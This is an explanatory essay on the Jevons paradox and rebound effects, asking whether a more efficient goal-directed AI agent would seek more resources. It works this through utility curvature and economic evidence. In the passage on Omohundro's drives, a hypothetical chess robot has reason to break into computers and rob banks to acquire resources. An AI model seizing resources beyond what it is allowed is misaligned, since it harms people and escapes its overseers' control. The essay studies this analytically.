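# The Jevons paradox and whether efficiency makes an AI agent less resource-hungry

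## What Jevons observed and why the question arises for AI

The Jevons paradox occurs when people learn to use a resource more efficiently and total use of it rises as a result. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865. Economists have since applied the idea to motor fuel, water and farmland, and more recently to the computing power used for artificial intelligence. A similar question arises for AI systems that pursue goals. Such a system may get better at turning energy and materials into whatever it is trying to achieve, and it is not obvious whether it would then seek more of them or less. The answer matters to humans because they depend on the same resources.

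### Coal, engines and iron

Jevons published *The Coal Question* when Britain depended on coal and many people worried about how long the mines would last. He argued that using fuel more economically increases its consumption. Optimists expected better engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer, but Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with a smaller consumption of it.

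Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. His table lists the average engine of 1769 at 5.59 million pounds, James Watt's improved engine of 1776 at 21.6 million, and the average Cornish engine of 1830 at 43.35 million, nearly eight times the 1769 figure. Meanwhile, steam power spread from draining mines to supplying towns with water and driving factory machinery. The earliest engine, Thomas Savery's, let steam act directly on the water, with no piston between them, and lost so much heat that it cost too much to run. In Jevons's words, it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Steam engines became large consumers of fuel only after later engineers reduced their fuel costs.

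Ironmaking was a second case. Scottish ironmasters adopted the hot blast, which feeds preheated air into the furnace, and the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of what it had been. Total coal consumption then rose tenfold. If both figures are right, the furnaces were producing about thirty times as much iron as before.

Jevons reasoned that the coal a trade burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for the same yield, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of pig iron falls and buyers want more of it, until the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. He admitted that this might not happen within every trade, but argued that cheap iron also stimulates other trades that burn coal, and that cheap power makes new uses profitable. He expected a better engine to greatly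 expand steam ploughing, sewage pumping and steam navigation. Blair Fix, in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024), calls this spread into new uses "technological sprawl".

Jevons left household fires out of the argument. He thought that if families chose to go without a good fire, most of the coal they saved would remain for posterity, but households burned only about a third of the total. In any case, the paradox concerns only more efficient use of a resource, not going without it.

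Jevons's wider forecast was too high. British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tons, about half of what his extrapolation implied. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated". Clark and Foster quote him with some sympathy in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001), but they also call the chapter on fuel economy a pioneering insight of ecological economics. That distinction seems right, because Jevons could overestimate how long coal use would keep growing and still be right about how better engines affected it.

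### Efficiency, rebound and backfire

Efficiency, written A, is the valued output a user gets from each unit of a resource. If output is Y and resource use is R, then Y = A × R. For a car, Y is the distance driven, R is the fuel burned and A is kilometres per litre.

Take a driver who covers 10,000 kilometres a year on 800 litres of fuel, and suppose a new car needs half as much fuel per kilometre. With no change in driving, fuel use falls to 400 litres. That 400-litre reduction is the expected saving. But each kilometre is now cheaper, and the driver may travel further. Rebound is the share of the expected saving that the extra use takes back:

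rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

| Distance after the change | Fuel used | Change in fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 400 litres | −50% | 0% |
| 12,000 km | 480 litres | −40% | 20% |
| 20,000 km | 800 litres | none | 100% |
| 25,000 km | 1,000 litres | +25% | 150% |

If a car needs half as much fuel per mile but is driven 20% farther, fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%. Rebound is then 20%, because a fifth of the expected saving is lost. If distance doubles, the whole saving is lost and rebound is 100%. Rebound above 100% is called backfire, and it means total use is higher than it would have been without the improvement. The Jevons paradox refers to backfire, whereas ordinary rebound leaves part of the saving in place.

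The car example covers only what economists call direct rebound, the extra use of the service that has become cheaper. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, adds indirect effects. For instance, the driver may use the money saved on petrol to pay for an overseas flight, which also burns fuel. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

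Jevons's evidence also has a weakness. Rebound is defined by comparing actual use with the use that would have occurred without the improvement, which nobody observes, but Jevons compared use before and after the improvement. If the hot blast had caused the whole tenfold rise in Scottish coal use, rebound would have been about 1,450%. But Jevons himself quoted a passage that attributes the iron trade's growth to the hot blast only "in some part".

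Even so, Jevons may have been right about steam. Sorrell considers backfire most likely for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, especially when producers adopt them early in their development. It is much less likely for a dedicated energy-saving product such as thermal insulation. People in a warm house want little more heat, but a factory owner can find new uses for cheaper power.

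### Agents that convert resources into utility

The economist's model of a rational agent links the Jevons paradox to AI. In this model, a utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A chess-playing system might score a future by how many games it wins. Winning is then its final goal, and anything it pursues only as a means to winning is an instrumental goal. Such an agent "wants" electricity if having it would raise the agent's expected score, whether or not the agent feels anything.

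In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, a 2007 lecture on self-improving AI, Steve Omohundro described such agents as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy able to do work). He argued that having more of them helps an agent achieve almost any goal. From this he derived several "drives", tendencies that a system will follow unless its goals give it a reason not to. These include an efficiency drive, to get more out of the resources the agent already has, and an acquisition drive, to obtain more resources.

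*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses a chess robot to illustrate why an agent would seek both efficiency and more resources. The robot benefits from better search algorithms because a one-time effort to improve them helps it for the rest of its existence. It also benefits from more processors, and from money for chess books and tutors. Its utility function doesn't penalize breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it has a reason to do both to get these resources.

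In Omohundro's 2007 lecture, an efficient agent keeps the same resources and does more with them. He did not define the efficiency drive as restraining the drive to acquire. Whether the agent would also seek more resources, and whether it would seek them harder than before, is a separate question.

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" leaves the same question open. It holds that a system should divide resources among its parts so that the marginal benefit of adding more is equal in each. His example is the heart and lungs, which compete for room in the body. If a little more room would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, a designer should move room to the heart until the benefits are equal. Now suppose heart tissue becomes twice as good at pumping. The designer might shrink the heart, because half the tissue does the old job, or enlarge it, because the body can put a much stronger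 flow of blood to use. Marginal benefits should be equal in either case, so the principle alone doesn't determine which will occur.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such goal is "technological perfection", which at its simplest means seeking more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into valued outputs, an increase in A. A software agent might look for algorithms that run faster on the same hardware, and a builder for methods that need less material and energy. Bostrom lists resource acquisition, an increase in R, separately. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and he notes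 that people have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns but aren't said to have a drive to do so.

Some philosophers doubt how much this reasoning can establish. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in arguments that AI systems will seek power. For the present question, the reasoning has a narrower gap. If more energy would help an agent, then an extra joule has some value to it, but that joule may not be worth what the agent must give up to get it, and a gain in efficiency may not make the joule worth more.

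### Why intuition points both ways

If an agent has to produce a fixed output and learns to do so with half the energy, its energy use halves. This is R = Y ÷ A with Y held fixed. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency will not restrain the energy use of today's AI, but accepts that it did lower costs and emissions in a setting where the demand for computation was finite. Bostrom rejects a similar idea about a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that faces no competitors. The idea is that it might acquire only enough computing power to run its own mind and some virtual reality. His main reason for rejecting this is that advanced technology would make further resources more useful and easier to acquire.

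The opposite argument is that an agent that gets twice as much out of each joule has more to gain from obtaining another. Mine owners had little reason to buy coal for Savery's engine but good reason to buy it for Watt's. In the same way, an extra processor that was not worth its price to the chess robot may become worth buying once better algorithms let the robot win more games with it.

Each argument is valid under its own assumption. The first assumes that the agent wants a fixed amount of output, while the second assumes that each extra unit is worth the same however much the agent already has. Neither assumption holds for most goals. A more efficient agent gets more output from each joule, but it also already has more output, so the next unit may matter less. Whether efficiency makes the agent seek more or fewer resources depends on how fast the value of extra output falls, and this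 condition can be stated exactly.

### Per task, per agent and in total

People also reach opposite answers because they are talking about different quantities. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation inside firms, warns against treating the Jevons analogy as a law, partly because the result depends on how broadly the measured activity is defined. In its example, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions now checks all of them, so it runs ten times as many checks. Computing power per check falls whether each check needs a twentieth or a fifth of what it did before, but the firm's total use halves in the first case and doubles in the second.

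Three questions therefore need separate answers:

- How much of a resource does one task take? Greater efficiency lowers this by definition.
- How much does one agent want in total? This depends on how many more tasks the agent takes on, and so on its goals and on what the resource costs it.
- How much do all agents use together? This depends also on how many agents there are, and on how they trade and compete.

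Energy use per agent can fall while total energy use rises. Suppose an improvement halves the energy per task, each agent performs 50% more tasks, and the number of agents doubles because they are cheaper to run. Each agent then uses 25% less energy than before, but all of them together use 50% more. Jevons similarly distinguished between coal consumption per person and total consumption in Britain. He estimated that the population had about doubled since the start of the century while coal consumption had grown at least eightfold, so consumption per person had risen about fourfold and population growth accounted for the rest.

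Much of Jevons's mechanism requires many agents. New capital enters a trade, the price falls, customers buy more, and other industries expand in turn. A single AI with no rivals and no customers has no market price to respond to. A narrower point still applies to it, which is that a use of energy too wasteful to be worthwhile can become worthwhile when each joule does more. Whether a use is worthwhile to such an agent depends on the value of the best other use it could make of the same energy.

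## When efficiency raises an agent's demand: the condition worked out

Because R = Y ÷ A, a 1% rise in efficiency lowers resource use by about 1% if output stays the same, and each 1% of growth in output puts about 1% back. Written with elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent), this becomes:

elasticity of R with respect to A = elasticity of Y with respect to A − 1

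Sorrell and John Dimitropoulos set out this identity for energy in a 2006 working paper that later became a standard journal article on rebound. The rebound equals the elasticity of output, so backfire occurs when it is above one. In one of their examples, a 1% fall in the fuel cost of a kilometre leads people to drive 0.1% further, so making cars 10% more efficient reduces petrol use by about 9%.

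The identity is arithmetic, so using it to make predictions requires knowing how output responds to efficiency. Economists usually infer this response from prices. For example, doubling the distance a car travels per litre has the same effect on the fuel cost of a kilometre as halving the price of fuel, so they study how driving changes when fuel prices change. But Sorrell and Dimitropoulos point out that efficient equipment often costs more to buy, which makes rebound smaller than fuel costs alone suggest. In *The Microeconomic Theory of the Rebound Effect and Its Welfare Implications*, Chan and Gillingham (2015) found that the common formulas can give biased estimates, and that the bias depends on which goods are substitutes and which are complements.

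The same threshold appears in a recent model of computing. Bitcoin miners use electricity on calculations that have no other use, and some researchers propose that miners do useful calculations instead, such as the matrix multiplications that AI systems need. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) shows that this change can raise total electricity use. The mining reward subsidizes useful computing, so the price falls and customers buy more. If the reward is small compared with the market for useful computing, total electricity use rises when the elasticity of demand is above one and falls when it is below one. In the paper's worked example, the elasticity is 3 and the reward is a quarter of what customers originally spent. The price falls by a sixth, demand grows by half and total electricity use rises by 20%, even though the useless calculations have stopped. The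 elasticity estimates that Hull and Sattath collected for cloud computing range from about 0.5 to 1.2, which is on both sides of the threshold.

### One agent choosing how much to take

A market's elasticity of demand has to be estimated from data, but the elasticity for a single agent that maximises utility follows from its utility function by a short derivation.

Suppose the agent gets utility u(Y) from output Y = A × R, and gives up c for every unit of the resource it uses. The cost c is measured in the same units as utility. It may be a price, the effort of obtaining the resource, or the value of the best other use. The agent chooses R to maximise

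u(A·R) − c·R

Suppose also that extra output is always worth something, but less and less as output grows. The agent then keeps taking the resource until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. That unit yields A units of output, each worth u′(Y), so the best choice of R satisfies

A·u′(A·R) = c

If efficiency rises by 1% while R stays fixed, each unit of the resource produces 1% more output, which by itself makes the resource 1% more valuable. But total output is also 1% higher, which lowers the value of the next unit of output by η percent. Here η = −Y·u″(Y)/u′(Y) is the curvature, which measures how fast the value of extra output falls as output grows. The value of one more unit of the resource therefore changes by 1 − η percent. The agent takes more of the resource if η is below 1, because another unit is now worth more than it costs, and cuts back if η is above 1, because the last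 unit is no longer worth its cost.

To find out by how much, take the logarithm of the condition A·u′(Y) = c and differentiate with c fixed. The result is that 1 − η × (elasticity of Y with respect to A) = 0, so the elasticity of output is 1/η. Subtracting one, as the identity requires, gives

elasticity of R with respect to A = 1/η − 1

Demand for the resource rises with efficiency if η < 1, stays the same if η = 1 and falls if η > 1. When η = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of output adds the same amount of utility.

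This is the same condition as in the market case. An agent whose output costs c/A per unit produces 1/η percent more when that cost falls by 1%, so its demand for output is elastic exactly when its curvature, η, is below 1. The two opposed intuitions about efficient agents describe the extreme cases. An agent that wants a fixed amount of output has infinite curvature, and one that values every unit equally has zero curvature.

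### What a doubling of efficiency does

The simplest utility functions have the same curvature at every level of output. Let A and c both start at 1, and scale each function so that the agent initially uses one unit of the resource.

| Curvature | Utility function | R at A = 2 | R at A = 100 | Rebound from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 2√Y | 2 | 100 | 300% |
| η = 1 | ln Y | 1 | 1 | 100% |
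| η = 2 | −1/Y | 0.71 | 0.10 | 41% |
| Fixed target | Y = 1 and no more | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0% |

For η = 0.5, the value of an extra unit of output is 1/√Y. When efficiency doubles, the agent keeps producing until 2/√Y = 1, at Y = 4. Producing four units at two per unit of resource takes R = 2, so resource use has doubled. For η = 2, the agent stops when 2/Y² = 1, at Y = 1.41, and needs 0.71 units of the resource. This agent also produces more than before, but not enough to use up the saving.

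The differences grow as efficiency improves further. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the first agent uses a thousand times as much as the third, though both started with the same amount.

Economists call the same quantity relative risk aversion when they measure it in people, because the curvature of utility also determines which gambles a person accepts. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* argues that constant values outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 imply choices that hardly anyone would make. At a fixed cost, doubling efficiency would raise resource use by 26% if the value were 0.75 and lower it by 9% if it were 1.15. So even if this estimate is right for people, it doesn't settle whether efficiency raises or lowers resource use, and an AI's utility function need not resemble a person's.

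### A bounded agent can want more before it wants less

Curvature can also change as output grows. Take the utility function u(Y) = 1 − e^(−Y), which starts at 0 and approaches a ceiling of 1. Its curvature is Y. The first units of output are nearly equal in value, but at high output another unit adds almost nothing.

With c = 1 the agent's condition is A·e^(−AR) = 1, which gives

R = ln(A) ÷ A

| Efficiency A | Resource use R |
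|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 2.72 (the number e) | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

Up to A = 1, the agent uses none of the resource because even the first unit isn't worth its cost. Savery's steam engine was in this position because it used too much coal to be worth running. Above A = 1, resource use rises until A = e, where output and therefore curvature equal 1, and then falls. Whether efficiency appears to raise or lower the agent's demand therefore depends on which side of the peak someone observes.

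The rise and fall aren't a peculiarity of this one function. Multiplying the agent's condition by R gives

c·R = Y·u′(Y)

The left side is the total cost of the resources the agent uses. Because each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before, raising output from Y/2 to Y adds at least (Y/2)·u′(Y) to utility. If utility has a ceiling, this gain approaches zero as Y grows, so Y·u′(Y) does too. If utility also has a floor at zero output, Y·u′(Y) approaches zero as Y does, for the same reason. In between, it is positive. So for any smooth utility function of this kind that is bounded on both sides, resource use rises at some stage of progress and falls later, provided the cost per unit of resource stays fixed.

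*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, a paper on choices under extreme risk, proposes utility functions bounded both above and below, and finds that this property is closely tied to increasing relative risk aversion. In the terms used here, the curvature of such a function has to be below 1 somewhere near zero output and above 1 somewhere at high output.

### Lasting backfire and unbounded utility

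Whether efficiency keeps raising demand indefinitely depends on the curvature, η, at high levels of output. If η settles at some constant other than 1, the value of an extra unit falls roughly in proportion to Y^(−η). These values add up to an unlimited total as output grows if η < 1, but to a finite one if η > 1. Utility is therefore unbounded exactly when η < 1, which is also the condition for lasting backfire. In the earlier table, 2√Y grows without limit, while −1/Y stays below zero.

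Logarithmic utility is the borderline case. It has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that going from one unit of output to a million raises it by only 13.8. If each unit of the resource has a fixed cost c, the agent uses 1/c units, however efficient it becomes. The agent always prefers more output, but it gets the extra output entirely from better technology.

Close to this borderline, an agent's demand can fall even if its utility is unbounded. For example, the utility function ln(ln Y), defined for output Y above 1, grows without limit. Its curvature is 1 + 1/ln Y, which approaches 1 as Y grows but always stays above it, so resource use falls as efficiency improves.

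If utility has a ceiling and the cost is fixed, Y·u′(Y) goes to zero at high output, and resource use goes to zero with it. Lasting backfire at a fixed cost therefore requires unbounded utility, but unbounded utility doesn't guarantee backfire. The absence of a ceiling is thus not enough to show that an agent has an endless appetite for resources, which also depends on how fast the value of extra output falls and what happens to the cost.

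### When the cost of resources changes

So far we have assumed that c is positive and fixed, and that each unit of output is worth less than the one before. The results change considerably when these assumptions fail.

The first case is an agent with linear utility, u(Y) = Y, which values every unit of output equally. Its net gain is (A − c) × R, so it takes nothing when efficiency A is below c and all the resources it can reach when A is above c. The elasticity formula breaks down because η is zero, and demand jumps when A passes c. Further efficiency gains don't raise demand, because the agent is already using them all.

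A very low cost has a similar effect on agents with other goals. With constant curvature, the complete formula is

R = A^(1/η − 1) × c^(−1/η)

With A held at 1, the η = 2 agent, which became more frugal with efficiency, uses ten times as much of the resource if the cost c falls to a hundredth, and a hundred times as much if it falls to a ten-thousandth. The bounded agent's use grows much more slowly. At cost c it uses ln(A/c) ÷ A, so at A = 100 a millionfold fall in cost raises its use only from 0.05 to 0.18. But this increase has no limit either. As c approaches zero, any agent that always prefers more output ends up taking everything available.

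An agent's utility can therefore have a ceiling without the agent ever having enough. The function 1 − e^(−Y) approaches 1 but never reaches it, so each extra unit of output adds some utility. If resources are free, even a tiny gain is reason enough to take more. Only an agent with a target it can fully reach would leave free resources alone.

Resources are rarely free in this sense for an agent with more than one goal, because using them for one goal leaves less for another. Suppose an agent splits a fixed stock of resources equally between two goals with the same constant curvature η, then becomes twice as efficient at the first. The ratio of the first goal's resources to the second's becomes 2^(1/η − 1). With η = 0.5, the first goal's share rises from 50% to 67%. With η = 2, it drops to 41%. The share again rises only when η is below 1, but total use doesn't change, because the agent was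 already using the whole stock.

*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) reaches the same result for a worker's time. In its model, a job combines several tasks, and the worker divides their time among them. Getting better at a task increases the time spent on it only if the tasks are substitutes, meaning that more of one can readily make up for less of another. If every task has to reach a set level, a worker who gets better at one finishes it sooner and spends the saved time elsewhere.

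The remaining case is one where the same progress that raises A also makes resources easier to obtain. An AI that designs better machines may get more from each kilogram of metal and also mine metal more cheaply. Whether the two go together is a question about technology, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose c falls in proportion to 1/A, so that it halves whenever efficiency doubles. The cost of a unit of output, c/A, then falls to a quarter. Output responds twice as strongly as before, and

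elasticity of R with respect to A = 2/η − 1

If cost halves when efficiency doubles, the threshold moves from η = 1 to η = 2. An agent with η = 1.5 would use 21% less of the resource after a doubling of efficiency at fixed cost, but 26% more if the cost also halved. With both changes, an agent with logarithmic utility (η = 1) would double its resource use.

This also means that utility no longer has to be unbounded for demand to keep rising with efficiency. Utility functions with a constant curvature between 1 and 2 have a ceiling, yet an agent with such a function would now want more of the resource with every improvement. For the agent with utility 1 − e^(−Y), resource use still peaks and then declines, because the curvature eventually exceeds any threshold. At each level of efficiency above 1, however, this agent uses twice as much as it would have at the original cost.

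### Energy as one input among several

The one-agent model also assumes that a single resource produces all the output. Most production needs several inputs, and efficiency in one of them may barely lower the total cost. Suppose each unit of output requires fixed amounts of labour, machinery and energy, and energy makes up a share s of the cost. A 1% gain in energy efficiency then lowers the cost of output by only s percent, and output rises by s/η percent. Backfire now requires η < s. If energy is a tenth of the cost, the curvature η must be below 0.1, which means utility must be close to linear.

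This idea is central to one side of an older dispute among economists. In the 1980s Daniel Khazzoom and Len Brookes separately argued that energy efficiency could raise energy use. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) named their claim the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate: efficiency improvements that pay for themselves raise energy use above what it would have been without them. Saunders gave the claim a formal basis by testing it in the standard model of economic growth, where an economy produces output from capital, labour and energy.

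The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. A 2007 technical report from UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, summarises what Saunders found for the most common assumptions:

- If producers must use inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0), greater energy efficiency always saves energy.
- If energy keeps a constant share of total cost (σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas function), greater efficiency always backfires.
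- If σ can take other constant values, and energy combines with capital and labour taken together, efficiency saves energy only when σ is below 1 − s.

Substitution matters because efficiency makes work done by energy cheaper relative to work done by people. In UKERC's example, a factory rearranges its assembly line so that machines replace some of the workers, who then increase production elsewhere. The factory gets more work from each unit of energy, but it also uses energy for more of the work. In a test close to the one for a single agent, Saunders asks whether an extra unit of energy becomes more or less valuable when efficiency improves and energy use stays the same.

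Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, restates the third case as a formula in which short-run rebound equals σ ÷ (1 − s). If σ is 0.7 and energy's share of costs (s) is 10%, rebound is 78%. In Stern's long-run case, producers also add capital and output grows a little more, which raises rebound to about 83%. With σ = 1, the short-run formula gives 111%. Stern cites research placing σ between 0.6 and 1, so most of that range gives large rebound without backfire.

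Richard Howarth objected in 1997 that Saunders had treated energy services as if they came from energy alone, when a warm room also requires a boiler. Howarth assumed that these services need energy and equipment in fixed proportions. He concluded that backfire is unlikely because energy is a small part of the cost of the service and the service is a small part of the cost of output. Saunders replied that this conclusion depended on the assumption of fixed proportions. When he let energy and equipment substitute for each other, as in a Cobb–Douglas function, backfire returned.

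Both men were right about their own models, which makes it hard to settle the matter with these models. Saunders (2008) acknowledged this in *Fuel conserving (and using) production functions*. He compared eight functions that economists use or might use, and showed that the choice of function can determine the answer in advance. The way a model groups its inputs can also determine the answer. UKERC reports that the third case above always leads to backfire if energy is first combined with capital or with labour, instead of with the two together.

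Saunders used published cost estimates for five American sectors to calculate the rebound from better energy efficiency, which ranged from 106% in agriculture to 207% in communications. He later found that the type of function behind these estimates always produces backfire if it is made to satisfy a standard requirement of economic theory everywhere, as it had been here. The figures therefore provide little evidence about agriculture or communications. UKERC judged the evidence for the postulate suggestive but not definitive. The theory shows that backfire is possible in a whole economy, but measurement is needed to determine how often it happens.

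These calculations mostly hold prices fixed. Lemoine (2018), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, let them adjust. At fixed prices, he found backfire whenever σ is above 1. When prices move, a more efficient industry can sell its product more cheaply and attract more customers, which usually increases energy use. But the prices of labour and capital also change, which usually reduces it. If all consumer industries have the same technology, the two effects cancel exactly. Backfire is much more likely when the improvement occurs in the energy industry, because this makes energy cheaper for everyone else. In the one-agent model, such an improvement lowers c rather than raising A, and lowering c increases resource use at any finite curvature.

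### Basic needs and growing wealth

An agent may also need a minimum output before anything else matters to it. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (Britto, Oliveira and Kleinebrahm, 2026) models a household that needs minimum amounts of heating and other goods. The household decides when to pay for insulation and how to spend or invest the rest of its money. In the model's solution, the fuel used for the minimum level of heating falls in proportion as efficiency improves. The fuel used for extra comfort depends on the household's disposable wealth and the price of fuel, and efficiency affects it only by changing that wealth.

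The one-agent model shows the same pattern when utility is ln(Y − m), where m is the minimum. Resource use is then m/A + 1/c. The first term is the amount needed to produce the fixed minimum, which shrinks as efficiency rises. The second is the constant demand that comes from logarithmic utility. The minimum raises curvature above 1, most of all when the agent produces barely enough, so the agent uses fewer resources as it becomes more efficient.

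That effect wears off as the need becomes cheap to meet. Replace the logarithm with a square root, so that utility is 2√(Y − 10), and let c = 1. Resource use is then 10/A + A:

| Efficiency A | For the minimum | Beyond the minimum | Total R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

As its efficiency improves, this agent demands fewer resources at first, then more with each further improvement. The bounded agent does the reverse. This agent's early savings come from meeting the minimum with fewer resources, and they are almost no help in predicting what it will do once the minimum is a small part of its output.

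The model with subsistence needs fits some evidence about households poorly. With wealth held fixed, it implies that households close to the minimum respond least to better efficiency, since most of their heating is a necessity. But Sorrell and Dimitropoulos report that evaluations of energy policies often find more rebound in poorer households, because their homes are still colder than they would like. They also expect rebound to decline rapidly once a home is warmer than about 22°C. A realistic utility function for heating probably needs a comfortable maximum as well as a minimum, and Britto and colleagues suggest that an upper bound on heating would improve their model.

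Their model also accounts for changes in household wealth, which the one-agent formula leaves out. Insulation can make a household richer, and a richer household spends more on everything, including heat. If the savings on fuel at the minimum level of heating exceed the loan payments, backfire becomes more likely over time, because the household's wealth tends to grow and its spending grows with it. Otherwise, the model predicts no backfire on average.

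A typical German family home falls into the second group. Insulating it costs €120,000 and makes heating five times as efficient, but the fuel saved at the minimum temperature doesn't pay for the loan. The model's household invests only once its wealth reaches about €430,000, nearly ten times its initial €45,000. It then keeps the house considerably warmer, but its fuel use still falls sharply.

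## How much of the saving is lost in whole economies

The German household in Britto and colleagues' model ends up with a warmer house and still burns less fuel. Most measurements of single households and appliances also show people taking back part of the saving, but far from all of it. Estimates of rebound for whole economies are much higher, and several are close to 100%. One reason is that an economy has more ways to use up a saving than a household does. Another is that rebound is much harder to measure in a whole economy, which also makes the high estimates less certain.

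### More of the cheaper service

Direct rebound is the best-measured kind. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) reviewed how demand for petrol, driving and electricity responds to price in rich countries, using only studies whose methods they considered reliable. The results generally imply a direct rebound of 5–40%, and most fall between 5% and 25%. The highest figure, 46%, is for driving in Germany, which has more expensive petrol and better public transport than the United States. Estimates for poorer countries are mostly between 10% and 40%, but they are based on weaker data.

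For some household equipment the rebound is smaller still. In one field experiment, researchers gave American households more efficient washing machines, and the households' response implied a rebound of about 6%. In Germany, households that replaced a light bulb with a more efficient one chose bulbs that were 23% brighter on average and left them on about 6.5 minutes longer each day. Together these changes offset 6.3% of the expected saving.

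The effect is small because many of these needs saturate. People want only so much light in a living room, and a driver has only so many hours in a day. Fuel is also only part of the cost of driving. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *What is the Rebound Effect?*, put it at 11.2 of the 58 cents that an American pays to drive a mile, so a car that needs half the fuel makes a mile only about 10% cheaper. If the owner then drives 6% more, 6% of the expected fuel saving is lost to rebound. The Breakthrough Institute, in *CO2 Scorecard Misses the Point (Again) on Rebound and Efficiency*, argues that rebound in general is larger than such examples suggest, but agrees that it is small for driving, because most people in rich countries already drive about as much as they need to.

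American petrol demand fits this explanation. A 10% rise in price cut petrol use by 2–3% in the short run in the late 1970s, but by less than 1% in the early 2000s. Saturation is probably not the only cause, since incomes also rose over those decades.

A Mexican programme helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7% after a household replaced its refrigerator, and it rose after a household replaced its air conditioner. The households also received a subsidy, and the new machines may have been larger or quieter, so the increase is not necessarily backfire. Gillingham and colleagues therefore distinguish a "zero-cost breakthrough", which raises efficiency and changes nothing else, from a policy that also changes the product's price and quality. Only the response to a zero-cost breakthrough is rebound in the strict sense.

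### Savings spent on other things

Indirect rebound depends on what people buy with the money they save, because a flight uses a lot of energy per dollar and a book very little. Most of the recent studies that Gillingham and colleagues reviewed estimate it at 5–15%. It could also be negative. Stern cites the economist Karen Turner's argument that producing a dollar's worth of energy takes more energy than producing a dollar's worth of most other goods. When people move their spending from energy to other goods, the energy supply industry uses less energy too.

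Gillingham and colleagues conclude that direct and indirect rebound together usually come to 20–40%. Some estimates are higher. A study of British households, using an approach Stern considers sensible, found total rebound of 41% for more efficient use of gas, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel. It tracked greenhouse gas emissions through the supply chains of everything households buy, but held the prices of other goods fixed.

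### Prices, investment and growth

The remaining channels work through the whole economy. If American cars need less petrol, the world oil price falls and other people buy more oil. In a simple market, the share of the saving lost in this way is

price rebound = d ÷ (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which buyers increase their demand when the price falls by 1%, and s is the percentage by which producers cut their supply. With d = 0.4 and s = 1, about 29% of the saving is lost. With d = 0.6 and s = 0.2, the loss is 75%. Gillingham and colleagues think that oil supply responds strongly to price in the long run, and therefore expect 20–30%.

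The price effect cannot cause backfire by itself. The price falls only because total demand has fallen, so if the whole saving disappeared, the price would return to its original level.

Rebound through economic growth has no such limit. Energy-intensive industries become more profitable and attract investment. An innovation may also spread, as when lighter materials developed for aircraft make cars lighter. In a recession, the money people save on energy can put idle workers and machines back to work. Jevons relied on effects like these, which are the hardest to measure. Gillingham and colleagues expect them to be small, because energy and other inputs mostly complement rather than replace each other. They put total rebound at roughly 60%: 30% from direct and indirect rebound, 25% from the oil price and 5% from growth. They call this a subjective assessment and accept that rebound could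 sometimes be larger.

Total rebound depends heavily on which channels a researcher counts. *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I* (Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway, 2025) develops a framework that adds up the channels for a single device, including the energy needed to manufacture it. With an assumed multiplier for economic growth, rebound is 56% for a more efficient car and 67% for a more efficient lamp. *Part II* (Heun, 2025) reports that the lamp's rebound can reach 127.9% when the calculation includes an effect on energy prices. In the simple market above, a price effect could not turn partial rebound into backfire, because the price would stop falling before the saving was gone. The lamp result therefore depends on how the calculation combines prices with growth.

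### Simulated economies

Most estimates for whole economies come from computable general-equilibrium models. These are large sets of equations for what households and firms buy and sell, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Researchers run the model twice, the second time with energy efficiency raised by, for example, 5%, and compare energy use. Economists rely on such simulations because a formal empirical test of Jevons's hypothesis "remains elusive" (Blackburn 2020).

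*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 general-equilibrium studies, with an average rebound of 58%, and 12 studies that used other methods, with an average of 71%. It concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings.

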